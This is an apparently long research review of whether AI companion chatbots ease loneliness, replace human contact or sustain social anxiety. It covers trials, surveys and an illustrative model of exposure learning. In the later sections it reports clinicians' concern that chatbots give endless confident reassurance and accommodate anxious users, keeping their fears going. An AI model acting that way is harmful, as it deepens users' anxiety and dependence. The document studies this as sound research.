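Loneliness improved only very slightly more with Flourish than on the waitlist (a standardized effect of 0.03). It was one of about a dozen outcomes, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), so it could easily be chance. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. A waitlist is also a lenient comparison. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises the company and holds shares in it.

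Flourish is an exception because it wasn't built to be a student's main source of company. Its chatbot, Sunnie, holds brief conversations and then suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. It also helps users communicate constructively and resolve conflicts. Cachia and colleagues suspect that these activities partly caused the social benefits, but they didn't test the activities separately from the chatbot.

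PsyPost describes the longest follow-up, in which users of the companion app Replika were also less lonely after one, three and five months than a control group with access to counseling and mental health events. The two groups had similar loneliness scores at the start, which makes the comparison more credible.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Comparison | When researchers measured loneliness | Result for chatbot users |
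|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, 676 online adults | Answering daily questions | Before and after each conversation for a week | Less lonely after each conversation, with no accumulation |
| UBC, 296 new students | A human peer or a one-sentence journal | Before and after two weeks | About the same as journaling, while students with peers improved |
| CESifo, 12,365 French adults, described by Osmonbekov | Usual routine | After four weeks | Lonelier |
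| Fang and colleagues, 981 adults | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Before and after four weeks | No significant difference between conditions |
| Cachia and colleagues, 486 students | Waitlist | Every two weeks for six weeks | Slightly less lonely |

The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues and the trial by Li's team both found that people felt better soon after talking to a chatbot, and neither found that this relief built up with repeated use. Their conclusions look contradictory because De Freitas and colleagues mainly looked for a change within 15 minutes and reported a success, while Li's team looked for one after two weeks and reported a failure.

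An AI companion also looks more effective when compared with a chatbot that only does arithmetic than when compared with a fellow student. In the 15-minute experiment, a human stranger did no better than the chatbot, but the stranger had no time to become a friend. The partners in Li's trial had two weeks, which may be long enough for a relationship to begin.

The six-week and five-month studies were the ones that found benefits, so the mixed results are hard to explain by chatbots simply ceasing to help after the first few days. The results may differ because of what the AI encouraged people to do or who took part. First-year students are surrounded by people who also want to make friends, so a prompt to talk to someone is easy to follow. Many of the French adults may already have had settled social lives, and so had more to lose if a daily chatbot session got in the way.

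None of these trials recruited people because their relationships were unstable, so their average results, like those of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, may not apply to people who fear abandonment.

### What a stranger can offer

Sam was designed to be an ideal friend, yet it did less to relieve loneliness than a randomly chosen student. To check whether Sam was less supportive than intended, Li's team had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations for empathy and engagement. Sam scored substantially higher than the human partners. A language model may overrate sympathy written by language models, but students would probably have noticed if Sam had been cold. A newer model might write better messages, but on this evidence a lack of empathy doesn't explain why Sam helped less.

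The same analysis found that students showed less empathy to Sam than to their human partners. Li thinks this may explain the loneliness scores. In her view, people feel that they matter when they give support as well as receive it, and a chatbot gives them no real opportunity to support someone. Her explanation is still a guess, because students who liked their partner might have been both kinder to them and less lonely without the kindness reducing their loneliness.

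Li offers other explanations that her trial didn't test. A homesick student may get more from hearing "me too" from someone in the same position than from a thoughtful paragraph by an AI that doesn't share the experience. A fellow student can also invite them to a game night, where they might meet several more people. Some pairs exchanged contact details, so their connections could continue outside the trial, but this doesn't show that those connections were the reason loneliness fell.

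Unpredictability could also play a part. Sam was bound to reply, so students couldn't take its replies as a sign that anyone wanted to talk to them. A human partner could have sent only the minimum one message a day, so students may have felt chosen when their partner wrote more. This is also speculation, because Li's team changed many things at once by replacing a chatbot with a person.

A developer couldn't make an AI's replies mean as much as a friend's by having it ignore some messages. A friend's reply means something because the friend had other things to do, whereas an AI that goes quiet at random is just unreliable. An AI also shouldn't act needy to give users someone to support, for the same reason that it shouldn't try to make them feel guilty.

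Human unpredictability may also be harder on people with unstable relationships than it was on the average student. If Mara's texting partner went silent on the fifth day because he had an exam, she might take it as proof that people always leave. Having more contacts might not be enough for her either, since social network size didn't fully explain the loneliness of people with BPD in the research that Reinhard and colleagues reviewed. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, told UBC that AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, who have fewer chances to meet anyone than students do. Mara has a partner and friends, so she isn't isolated in that sense. An AI could help her most on the fifth day, by suggesting that she wait before accusing the other student of dropping her.

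## Replacement of human contact

Substitution means that a person has less contact with other people than they would have had without the AI. It is difficult to prove because nobody can observe how much contact that person would have had otherwise.

Suppose Mara writes to an AI at eight, when she would otherwise have phoned her sister. The AI substitutes for the call. If she writes at eleven, when her sister is asleep and nobody else would answer, the AI fills a gap and she loses no human contact. On another evening she writes to the AI for ten minutes and then phones her sister anyway, so the AI supplements the call. Her chat history would look much the same each time, and a survey might record only that she talks to an AI a lot.

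She could also phone her sister as often as before but stop confiding in her about the quarrels, because she has already talked them through with the AI. Researchers usually measure how many people someone is close to or how many hours they spend with others, and would miss this change.

Proving that AI replaces human contact requires a measure of that contact and a comparison group that shows how much contact similar people have without the AI. Most of the research lacks either the measure or the comparison group.

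### Companionship on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Users with fewer people to talk to about private matters were somewhat more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship.

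Users who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being than those who came mainly for other reasons, such as entertainment or information. The gap was about as large as the one between single users and users in a relationship. It was smaller, but still present, when the researchers identified companionship use from users' own descriptions or from their chats.

Among people who used AI mainly for companionship, heavy and light users had about the same well-being, while among those who used it for other reasons, heavier users had higher well-being. The gap in well-being between the two groups was therefore wider among heavy users, but the study doesn't show that heavy companionship users were worse off than light ones.

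Confiding in the chatbot is more of a warning sign. Among companionship users, those more willing to confide had lower well-being. The most personal messages in the donated chats were often about emotional distress and sometimes about suicidal thoughts, so the people who confided most may have been the most distressed. Neither pattern was significant when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions instead of their stated main reason.

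Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a news summary of the study, reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks, but in the paper's own figures more intense use went with higher well-being, most strongly among those same people. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity went with well-being 0.25 higher for users with an average number of confidants, 0.36 higher for users whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 higher for users whose networks were one standard deviation larger. Heavy users with few confidants were better off than light users with few confidants, but still worse off than heavy users with many, because confidants mattered more than chatbot use did.

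Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends. The same results could also mean that chatbots partly make up for a lack of friends, although the researchers found no evidence that using them specifically for companionship made up for having few confidants. Users' general cheerfulness may instead explain the results, because the intensity scale asks whether users are proud of using chatbots, and cheerful people may be more enthusiastic about most things.

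The researchers surveyed everyone only once and didn't ask how much time people spent with others, so the survey can't show that anyone lost human contact. The researchers also acknowledge that low well-being may have led people to seek companionship from a chatbot.

### The year-long follow-up

In their year-long study, Zhang and colleagues did ask about time with other people. The two studies used the same recruitment platform and criteria over an overlapping period, so they probably share many participants and aren't independent evidence.

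At the follow-up, users who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with people in person. Someone one standard deviation above average in engagement would be 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with people, depending on whether the researchers measured engagement by intensity, companionship or self-disclosure. Users who spent more time with people tended to have higher well-being (an association of 0.14 to 0.15).

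Multiplying the two associations gives about −0.02 for the part of the link between engagement and well-being that in-person time explains. A large difference in chatbot use would therefore go with a barely noticeable difference in well-being through this route. For intensity, the association that remained after accounting for in-person time was −0.06, which is about three times as large, though not statistically significant. The abstract nevertheless describes lower in-person contact as the main explanation for the link.

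Even the link with in-person time may not reflect substitution. The researchers asked about in-person time only at the follow-up, so they can't tell which changed first, or whether anyone's contact had fallen at all. Some of the heavy users may always have spent little time with people. The question also covered only the past week, left out phone calls, and didn't distinguish arguments from pleasant time together.

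Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and started talking to a chatbot, without either causing the other. When the researchers modeled time spent with people, they adjusted for participants' age, gender, relationship status and how long they had used the platform, but not for how much time they had spent with people a year earlier.

Dropout adds uncertainty. Only 37% of the original participants returned, mostly because the others had left the recruitment platform. Those who came back had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower well-being. The researchers corrected for these differences statistically but couldn't correct for any they hadn't measured, such as a breakup during the year.

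They also tested whether the result depended on measuring chatbot use and well-being at the same time, by simulating people's chatbot use between the start and the follow-up. Heavier use still went with lower well-being, but the association weakened as the simulated use came closer to people's use at the start. One would expect this if part of the link came from how people were doing at the follow-up.

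### Lonely people seeking AI

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) tested both directions by repeatedly surveying more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. The surveys were four months apart, and 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

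People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly reduce their sense of connection.

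Both measures therefore support reverse causation, in which loneliness leads to AI use. The evidence that AI use leads to loneliness comes from one question about isolation, in an analysis that Folk and Dunn call exploratory. Dunn suggests that the broader measure captures something closer to a person's self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. That may be right, but neither measure tracks how much contact participants had with other people, so the panel study can't show that chatbots replaced it.

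Hedrih also reports that people who went through a breakup felt less connected four months later but didn't use chatbots more. This is some evidence against the idea that breakups lead people to turn to AI, although a question about the past four months could easily miss a week of heavy use. The finding also may not apply to relationships that nearly end every month, since it concerns one breakup in a year.

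Older adults show a different pattern. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for companionship scored 1.2 points lower on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9 than those who did not. The difference was 1.6 points for people with relatively few family and friends to rely on, and 0.7 points for people with relatively many.

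AI users' lower loneliness is what we would expect if AI filled gaps in human contact. A widower whose children live far away may have nobody to phone at ten in the evening, so talking to an AI then wouldn't replace human contact. The kind of reverse causation Folk and Dunn found can't explain the result, because it would make AI users lonelier than other people. But people who were less lonely to begin with may have been more willing to try something new, and the researchers didn't know how lonely anyone had been before using AI. They did adjust for education and confidence with smartphone apps.

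Among the 168 companionship users, each extra point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence on the AI was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness. By this estimate, a user about one and a half points above average in dependence would be roughly as lonely as someone who didn't use AI for companionship.

The Guangzhou result doesn't directly contradict the findings on Character.AI. Chen and colleagues compared people who used AI for companionship with people who didn't, many of whom may not have used AI at all. The Character.AI findings come from comparing chatbot users who had different reasons for using chatbots.

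In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says that, in her view, chatbots are worth having for people who badly lack company but shouldn't replace anything more fulfilling. She also says nobody knows whether they help people who are severely lonely.

### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence that AI replaces human contact comes from an experiment that took AI away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

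People who gave up AI for two weeks had more in-person interactions than the comparison group (0.18 standard deviations) and became slightly less lonely (0.10). The time they spent socializing did not rise significantly on average, but the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. They worked about as much as before, so the extra contact didn't seem to take time away from their jobs. Two weeks after the experiment they were still less lonely, although about 30% of the participants didn't answer the follow-up survey.

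This fits the definition of substitution because random assignment provides an estimate of how much contact similar people have without AI. Participants rarely used AI mainly for company. About four in five had used it socially at some point, but 84% used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that when they went without AI, they asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. An assistant that always answers may therefore replace human contact because people no longer need to ask each other for help.

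The effects were small and far from universal. When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of the people who gave up AI described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions. The participants who gave up AI also knew they were doing so, which may have prompted them to make plans or notice the people they saw. More of the one-day group dropped out (26% vs. 14%), but the results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this.

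Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who relies on a chatbot to get through the night would probably refuse, so the experiment provides little evidence about the people who might be harmed most by keeping the AI or giving it up.

Trials that gave people a chatbot have not found this. In the three-week trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games, the companion had no overall effect on people's relationships, and Fang and colleagues found that how people used ChatGPT made no significant difference to how much they socialized. A few weeks may be too short for a new chatbot to replace human contact. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, which fits this explanation, though daily time spent with AI made no difference to the effect.

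*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments with 517 students in total. Those who imagined using an emotionally intelligent chatbot reported less desire to socialize than those who imagined using a robotic one. These experiments add little, because people's answers after reading a scenario are a poor guide to whom they would actually contact.

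To settle whether AI replaces human contact for people like Mara, researchers would have to recruit people whose close relationships keep breaking down and who already use an AI for support. They would record participants' contact with other people for a month, then randomly assign them to keep the AI or go without it for several months. Those who lost it would need another source of help in a crisis. Call records and short daily diaries would be more reliable than asking participants at the end how sociable they had been. The diaries should cover whom they saw, how it went and whether they confided in anyone.

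A study could compare AI users who lose access with users who keep it. If those who lost access saw and confided in others more than those who kept it, the AI had been replacing human contact. If they saw people just as often but were lonelier at night, it had been giving them company they otherwise lacked. If they saw people less, it had been helping them maintain their relationships. A third group could use an AI that prompted them to contact someone, to test whether this design change would prevent any replacement of human contact.

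### Practicing for human contact

An AI can also lead people to have more human contact. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Dunn thinks the AI mainly helped them work out how to start.

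This is encouraging for Mara, who has to talk to her partner in the morning. The comparison shows that time with an AI doesn't have to reduce time with people, and that it may matter whether the AI treats her conversation with her partner as the goal. It doesn't show that she needs an AI to prepare, since ten minutes with a notebook might work as well.

Some Character.AI users describe similar benefits. In the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), one says chatbots help with practicing empathy and conflict resolution, and another reports getting better at handling awkward social situations. Others say the opposite. One reports having stopped making friends and become very lonely, and another wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore." The researchers chose these comments to illustrate themes, so the comments don't show which experience is more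 common. They also don't show whether the users who practiced got on better with people, which someone other than the user would have to confirm.

The wife who stopped talking to her husband listed this as a harm, and it seems like a clear case of substitution. But we can't tell from the comment how much they had talked before, or what those conversations were like.

### When human contact does harm

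None of these studies tested whether the effects differ for people whose existing relationships are volatile or abusive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future research examine factors including attachment style and support from other people. Some users are clearly in such situations, since the supplement lists physical abuse, neglectful parents and toxic relationships among the things people told their chatbots about.

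For people with unstable relationships, less human contact may be a relief. One user in the supplement said that chatbots respect boundaries while real people cross them, and thought this had skewed their view of relationships. That skew is a problem if ordinary friends now seem rude. But a woman whose partner takes her phone and blocks the door is right to expect better, and the AI may be the first place where she is treated with respect.

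The effect depends heavily on whose company the AI replaces. If Mara's partner were controlling, he might want her to stop calling her sister. An AI that replaced those calls would leave her more isolated with him, even if it was kind to her every night. If it instead replaced evenings spent pleading with him to forgive her, she might benefit, particularly if she used the time to see other people.

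Many volatile relationships aren't abusive, and talking to an AI could help or harm those. Talking to an AI at ten o'clock might keep Mara from sending a cruel message, and she and her partner might then have a better conversation in the morning. She would only have postponed contact with him. But if she talks to the AI every night and they never discuss his lateness, it has replaced a conversation they needed to have, and her partner no longer hears what is bothering her. Couples can also fight about the AI itself, as happened to a user whose partner was jealous of the characters.

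A study that only counts hours could easily get such cases wrong. If Mara spent two fewer hours a week quarreling with her partner and one more hour with her sister, the study would record a weekly loss of one hour of human contact.

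## Freedom from judgment and social anxiety

People who are afraid of being judged may like talking to an AI because it doesn't look bored or avoid them the next day. But one of the main treatments for social anxiety requires people to risk being judged, so talking to an AI that never judges them may leave out the part of treatment that helps.

### How social anxiety persists

*Exposure to virtual social interactions in the treatment of social anxiety disorder* (Kampmann, Emmelkamp and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that 12.1% of people in the US have social anxiety disorder at some point in their lives, and only about a third of people with the disorder seek treatment.

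Suppose Daniel believes his colleagues find him dull, so he eats lunch at his desk. This spares him an anxious half hour, so he is more likely to do it again tomorrow, and he never finds out whether he is right.

When Daniel can't get out of lunch, he relies on safety behaviors, which are things an anxious person does to prevent a feared outcome. He prepares two anecdotes, asks a lot of questions so that nobody asks him any, and leaves early. If lunch goes well, he credits the anecdotes and still believes people would find him dull if he spoke freely. Afterwards he asks a friend whether he sounded stupid. This reassurance-seeking can also be a safety behavior. His friend says no and Daniel feels better, but he needs to ask again after the next lunch.

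In exposure therapy, patients enter the situations they fear and try to do without their safety behaviors. Therapists used to explain its effects mainly by habituation, meaning that anxiety wears off with repetition. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) describes a newer explanation based on expectancy violation, the gap between what a patient predicts and what happens. On this account, the patient learns something new that competes with the old fear but doesn't erase it. To learn it, she has to tolerate the uncertainty long enough to notice that her prediction was wrong.

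Daniel might predict that a colleague will roll their eyes within ten minutes if he talks about his weekend. To test this, he goes to lunch without preparing any anecdotes, talks about his weekend and watches how people react. If he tells an AI about his weekend, he doesn't expect it to roll its eyes, so he learns very little about his colleagues from its polite interest.

### A simple model of learning from acceptance

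A small model shows how much this could matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let *V* be how strongly Daniel expects rejection, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (certain). Each time someone accepts him, *V* falls by *a* × *V*, where *a* is his learning rate, so he learns most when acceptance surprises him most. Suppose *a* is 0.3 and his *V* for people starts at 0.80. One friendly lunch lowers it to 0.56, and five friendly people lower it to 0.80 × 0.7⁵, or about 0.13.

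With an AI, Daniel's expected rejection starts at only 0.10, and five friendly conversations lower it by 0.08, to about 0.02. If one fifth of that learning carries over to people, his *V* for people falls from 0.80 to about 0.78. Further conversations would hardly help, because he can unlearn at most the 0.10 he started with, which would lower his *V* for people by only 0.02 in total.

The table shows what happens when Daniel does something different.

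| What Daniel does | Expected rejection by people afterwards |
|---|---|
| Meets five accepting people | 0.13 |
| Has five conversations with a kind AI | 0.78 |
| Does five role-plays in which he expects rejection at 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Does the same role-plays, but half the learning carries over | 0.59 |
| Has five conversations with a kind AI, then meets one accepting person | 0.55 |
| Meets five accepting people, but safety behaviors cut *a* to 0.1 | 0.47 |

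In the role-plays, the AI acts as a skeptical colleague who interrupts Daniel and looks unimpressed, but eventually accepts him. This helps more than kindness does, because Daniel has a real expectation to disprove, and it helps a lot more if the scene is realistic enough for him to apply the lesson at work. If the character stays critical throughout, Daniel can't learn that people will accept him, but he may learn that criticism is bearable, which is also useful.

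When Daniel goes from the kind AI to a real lunch, almost all of the improvement comes from the lunch. In this model, talking to the AI first is worthwhile mainly if it gets him to a lunch he would otherwise have skipped. If the five conversations lead him to skip one friendly lunch, he loses about 14 times as much learning as he gained from them.

People sometimes reject each other, so suppose a rejection raises *V* by *a* × (1 − *V*). If four colleagues are friendly to Daniel and the fifth snubs him, his *V* falls to 0.19 and then rises to 0.43. He is still much better off than when he started. But someone whose partners often leave would have many more such increases, and her fear would be a partly accurate prediction.

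The model's pessimistic prediction about kind AI depends on two assumptions: that Daniel hardly expects an AI to reject him, and that little of what he learns from it carries over to people. Trials of exposure to virtual people provide some evidence about the second assumption.

### Trials with virtual people

In virtual reality exposure, patients wear a headset and face computer-generated or filmed people. Like an AI, these people can't really reject anyone, and patients know it.

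The trial by Kampmann and colleagues is the most relevant, because it tested conversations with virtual people without adding other therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people with social anxiety disorder to virtual exposure, in-person exposure or a waitlist, 20 per group. Both treatments consisted of up to ten 90-minute sessions. Before and after treatment, participants had two minutes to prepare a speech on a subject such as nuclear power, then spoke for up to five minutes in front of a camera and a two-person jury.

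After either treatment, people spoke for longer and reported less social anxiety than those on the waitlist. But only in-person exposure reduced their fear of negative evaluation and improved how well they spoke, as rated by judges who didn't know which treatment they had received. Three months later, the people who had practiced in person had kept all of their gains on the questionnaires, while those who had practiced with virtual people had kept only a reduction in stress. The researchers had expected the two treatments to work equally well.

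Practice with virtual people helped somewhat, but less than practice with real people, and it helped least with the fear of being judged. This is roughly what the model predicts.

By contrast, Bouchard, Dumoulin and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual reality compared with in vivo exposure*, found that people with social anxiety disorder improved more on the main questionnaire when they practiced with virtual people than when they practiced in real situations, such as asking strangers on a date or wearing odd socks in public. The researchers had even told the virtual group not to practice in real life. They randomly assigned 59 people to a waitlist or to 14 weeks of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which patients also learn to question their anxious beliefs. In the therapy sessions, 17 patients practiced with virtual people and 22 in real situations. Both groups improved more than the waitlist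 on every measure, including an impromptu speech that assessors rated from video.

Patients in this trial had to deal with unfriendly virtual neighbors and refuse a persistent virtual shop assistant. They may have been nervous about these characters despite knowing they weren't real, which would have given them a fear to disprove. The therapy may also have helped them apply the lesson elsewhere, since they had spent six sessions examining their beliefs before any exposure. Alternatively, the difference between the trials may be due to chance, because each group had only about 20 people.

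Larger trials haven't settled the matter. *Virtual reality exposure therapy for social anxiety disorder* compared virtual exposure with group exposure and a waitlist in 97 people whose main fear was public speaking. According to the review *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders*, both treatments worked better than the waitlist, but neither outperformed the other. *Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With Virtual Reality Exposure Versus In-Vivo Exposure* (Arnfred, Zeka and colleagues, 2025) compared virtual with real-life exposure in group therapy for 177 Danish patients, 150 of whom had social anxiety disorder. The difference in results was close to zero after treatment (0.03 standard deviations) and a year after the start (0.10). But the researchers had wanted 302 patients and were missing a lot of data, so they drew no firm conclusion. Both groups also practiced in real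 situations as homework, which may have made up for any weakness of the virtual sessions.

The trials suggest that people can learn from partners who can't reject them. When a therapist helps, they probably learn more than the one fifth in the model. In the trial by Bouchard and colleagues, for example, the therapists chose scenarios with their patients and triggered the characters' replies. An anxious person alone with a companion app has nobody to pick a harder scene or notice that he is avoiding one.

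The behavior tests were also rather narrow. Giving a speech in front of a jury takes courage, but the jury doesn't reply, so someone could get good at it without finding it easier to talk to a colleague or a date.

### A chatbot for imagined exposure

No randomized trial appears to have tested exposure therapy with a generative AI chatbot and then measured how people behaved with others. Prototypes exist, but their designers face a trade-off between making practice easy to start and making it frightening enough to teach anything. *VChatter* (2025) describes a chatbot that simulates exposure therapy without a VR headset, partly because a virtual person's gaze might cause users more stress and encourage avoidance. The paper also acknowledges that text alone might not be immersive enough.

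A chatbot can instead help people imagine a frightening situation. In imaginal exposure, a patient writes a detailed script about something she fears and listens to a recording of it repeatedly. This can work as part of therapy. *Virtual Reality Exposure‐Enhanced Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* describes a pilot trial of 51 adolescents with social anxiety disorder, in which CBT with either imaginal or virtual exposure reduced symptoms more than a waitlist. Symptoms fell by 1.90 standard deviations with imaginal exposure and 1.31 with virtual exposure. The groups of 17 were too small to show that imaginal exposure works better, and the researchers measured only symptoms and fears, by questionnaire.

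Many people struggle to write vivid scripts. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot built to help. The user picks one of eight situations, such as a party, a job interview or a confrontation. The chatbot asks what has happened to her in such situations before, what she would see and hear, what other people would do and how she would feel. It then writes a present-tense script and turns it into a recording.

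Five therapists helped design the chatbot and then tried it. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 used it for two weeks and completed 88 exercises, most often about parties. One said it had helped them prepare to meet a new roommate without catastrophizing. Another found an interview easier because they had planned for it. The therapists thought the scripts were realistic, and one expected them to raise anxiety a little but keep it manageable. However, one user complained that the chatbot had "regurgitated" what they had said, and therapists wanted it to explore people's histories in more depth.

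These results show that people can use such a tool, but not that it reduces social anxiety. The researchers had no comparison group, didn't observe anyone in a social situation, and excluded people with severe symptoms. Participants scored 20.3 on average, just below the scale's threshold of 21 for mild social anxiety.

Daniel can't find out that his prediction is wrong by imagining a party, because he supplies the guests' reactions himself. The roommate and interview cases are more encouraging because both users were preparing to meet a real person, whose reactions could prove their predictions wrong. This fits the earlier experiment, in which people who used an AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it.

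### What surveys of anxious users show

Most people who use an AI for support aren't following an exposure plan. Surveys of ordinary use consistently find that socially anxious people rely on chatbots more. *People with social anxiety more likely to become overdependent* (Hedrih, 2023) describes an early survey by Bo Hu and colleagues of 516 Chinese users of conversational AI, which includes voice assistants such as Siri. People with more social anxiety reported more problematic use, especially if they thought of the AI as having a human-like mind. A later survey found the same pattern for attachment anxiety.

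*AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (Shen, Liu and Yan, 2026) surveyed 395 adult chatbot users in China and found a strong correlation of 0.62 between social anxiety and dependence on AI. Support from family and friends weakened the link only slightly. The questionnaire counted relying on a chatbot for information and everyday decisions as well as for comfort, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate harm. The paper also cites a four-week study in which social anxiety fell while people used a social chatbot.

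These surveys don't show whether the anxiety or the reliance on AI came first, and studies that followed people over time have had conflicting results. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. That study wasn't specifically about social anxiety.

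Jiangnan Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in one survey were more anxious about social interaction in the next, even after accounting for their earlier anxiety. The difference was small, about two points on an 80-point scale for a student one standard deviation above average in perceived support. Since average anxiety fell by seven points between the first two surveys, many students who felt supported by AI probably also became less anxious, but by less than other students.

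Between the second and third surveys, feeling supported by AI also predicted less loneliness, but only among students who already felt well supported by people. A chatbot could therefore make someone feel less alone but more nervous around others. This could happen if it comforted them without giving them practice at being judged.

But Hu's study is weak evidence that AI support causes social anxiety. Hu didn't measure how much time students spent with other people, and a model meant to separate lasting differences between students from changes within each student didn't produce a stable result. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The share of students with at least moderate depressive symptoms rose from 55% to 73% between the second and third surveys, although the average score and the spread of scores barely changed.

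### Reassurance that never runs out

Several clinicians argued in 2026 that an AI's patience could keep anxiety going. None tested this in a trial, and much of their writing is about obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people may repeatedly ask whether they locked the door or have done something terrible.

Zaboski and colleagues base their argument on what they call therapeutic friction, meaning the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that people need to go through to learn that a fear was mistaken. Other people usually provide some of this friction. Daniel's friend doesn't always answer at once, can't be sure how he came across and eventually gets tired of the question. An AI can answer within seconds, sound certain, tailor its answer to his exact worry and repeat this as often as he likes. It can also take over the role of relatives who accommodate an anxious person by changing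 their own behavior to spare that person distress, which keeps the problem going. Relatives may eventually refuse or join in the treatment, but an AI may not detect that its answers are part of the problem.

Elias Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist at Stanford, makes a similar point to Hepburn in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?* If someone asks a partner the same question three or four times, the partner stops answering and both feel awkward, whereas a chatbot keeps answering. He describes a perfectionist patient who used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip and now spends 10 to 12 with a chatbot, because it always helps him look for a better route.

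The psychologist Javad Abbasi Jondani applies the argument more directly to social anxiety, suggesting that people who find others intimidating may settle for a companion they can control and gradually lose their social skills (summarized in Dolan, 2026, *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms*). He developed these ideas partly by talking to chatbots as if he had various psychological difficulties. He calls his article a starting point and plans to test the ideas next.

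The case is less convincing for conversation in general than for repeated reassurance, where it rests on decades of experience with families who answer the same question every night. Daniel may chat to an AI about football without asking for reassurance, and that is unlikely to maintain his fear unless it keeps him away from other people. Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that an environment that never answers isn't ideal, and that an AI that hedges its answers should do less harm than one that sounds certain.

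Their claim would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give socially anxious people the same exposure task, then randomly assign them to get either instant, confident reassurance or a delayed or less certain answer. Half of each group would get the response from an AI and half from a person. If the claim is right, people who get instant, confident reassurance should learn less from the task, whether the reassurance comes from an AI or a person.

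Even deliberate use of AI in therapy can come close to being a safety behavior. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Exposure Therapy* describes a patient with a phobia of vomiting who had ChatGPT ask her general knowledge questions during the most frightening exposures. Her anxiety dropped within seconds. The therapist limited each conversation to seven minutes and explained beforehand that it was a temporary aid, because a patient who always had a quiz to distract her might never learn that she could cope without one.

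### A first step or a place to stay

The best argument for a nonjudgmental AI is that many socially anxious people won't start with anything harder. Bouchard and colleagues point out that patients avoid therapists much as they avoid other people, and often wait many years before getting help. They also cite research in which patients found virtual exposure less frightening than real-life exposure. If Daniel would never call a clinic, telling an AI at midnight that he is afraid of lunch is a first step.

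An easier start doesn't seem to make people more likely to finish. In the trial by Kampmann and colleagues, five of 20 people dropped out of virtual exposure and three of 20 dropped out of in-person exposure. Bouchard and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout either. But everyone in these trials had already agreed to be exposed to what they feared, and people who would refuse might benefit more from an easier start.

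Whether the AI is a first step for Daniel depends on what he does next. Suppose he practices describing his weekend to the AI in the first week and asks it to play a bored colleague in the second. In the third week he writes down what he expects to go wrong at lunch, goes, and then compares his prediction with what happened. By the sixth week he goes without practicing. His conversations with the AI have become harder and then less frequent, and he has done more with people.

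If he is relying on the AI instead of moving on from it, he might still be rehearsing the same lunch in the sixth week. He asks after every meeting whether he sounded stupid, rewords the question when the answer doesn't quite satisfy him, and won't message a colleague until the AI has checked the draft. When a lunch does go well, he credits the AI's script. He may also stop having the AI play a bored colleague and go back to the friendly version because it is more pleasant.

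How long he spends with the AI is a much poorer sign. An hour of practice before a job interview may help him, while ten two-minute requests for reassurance in a day may not. Zaboski and colleagues therefore propose that clinicians rate what patients use AI for, and record how often they use it without counting that toward the severity score. They accept that their case would be weaker if frequency predicted patients' progress better.

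The AI could notice some of these signs, such as a question it has already answered three times. It can't see whether Daniel went to lunch, but it can ask him. It can also ask what he predicted before telling him how he did. Aboujaoude also suggests that users give a chatbot standing instructions to limit certain topics or remind them to take a break. This might suit someone like Daniel, who could decide while calm how many times the chatbot should answer him when he is anxious.

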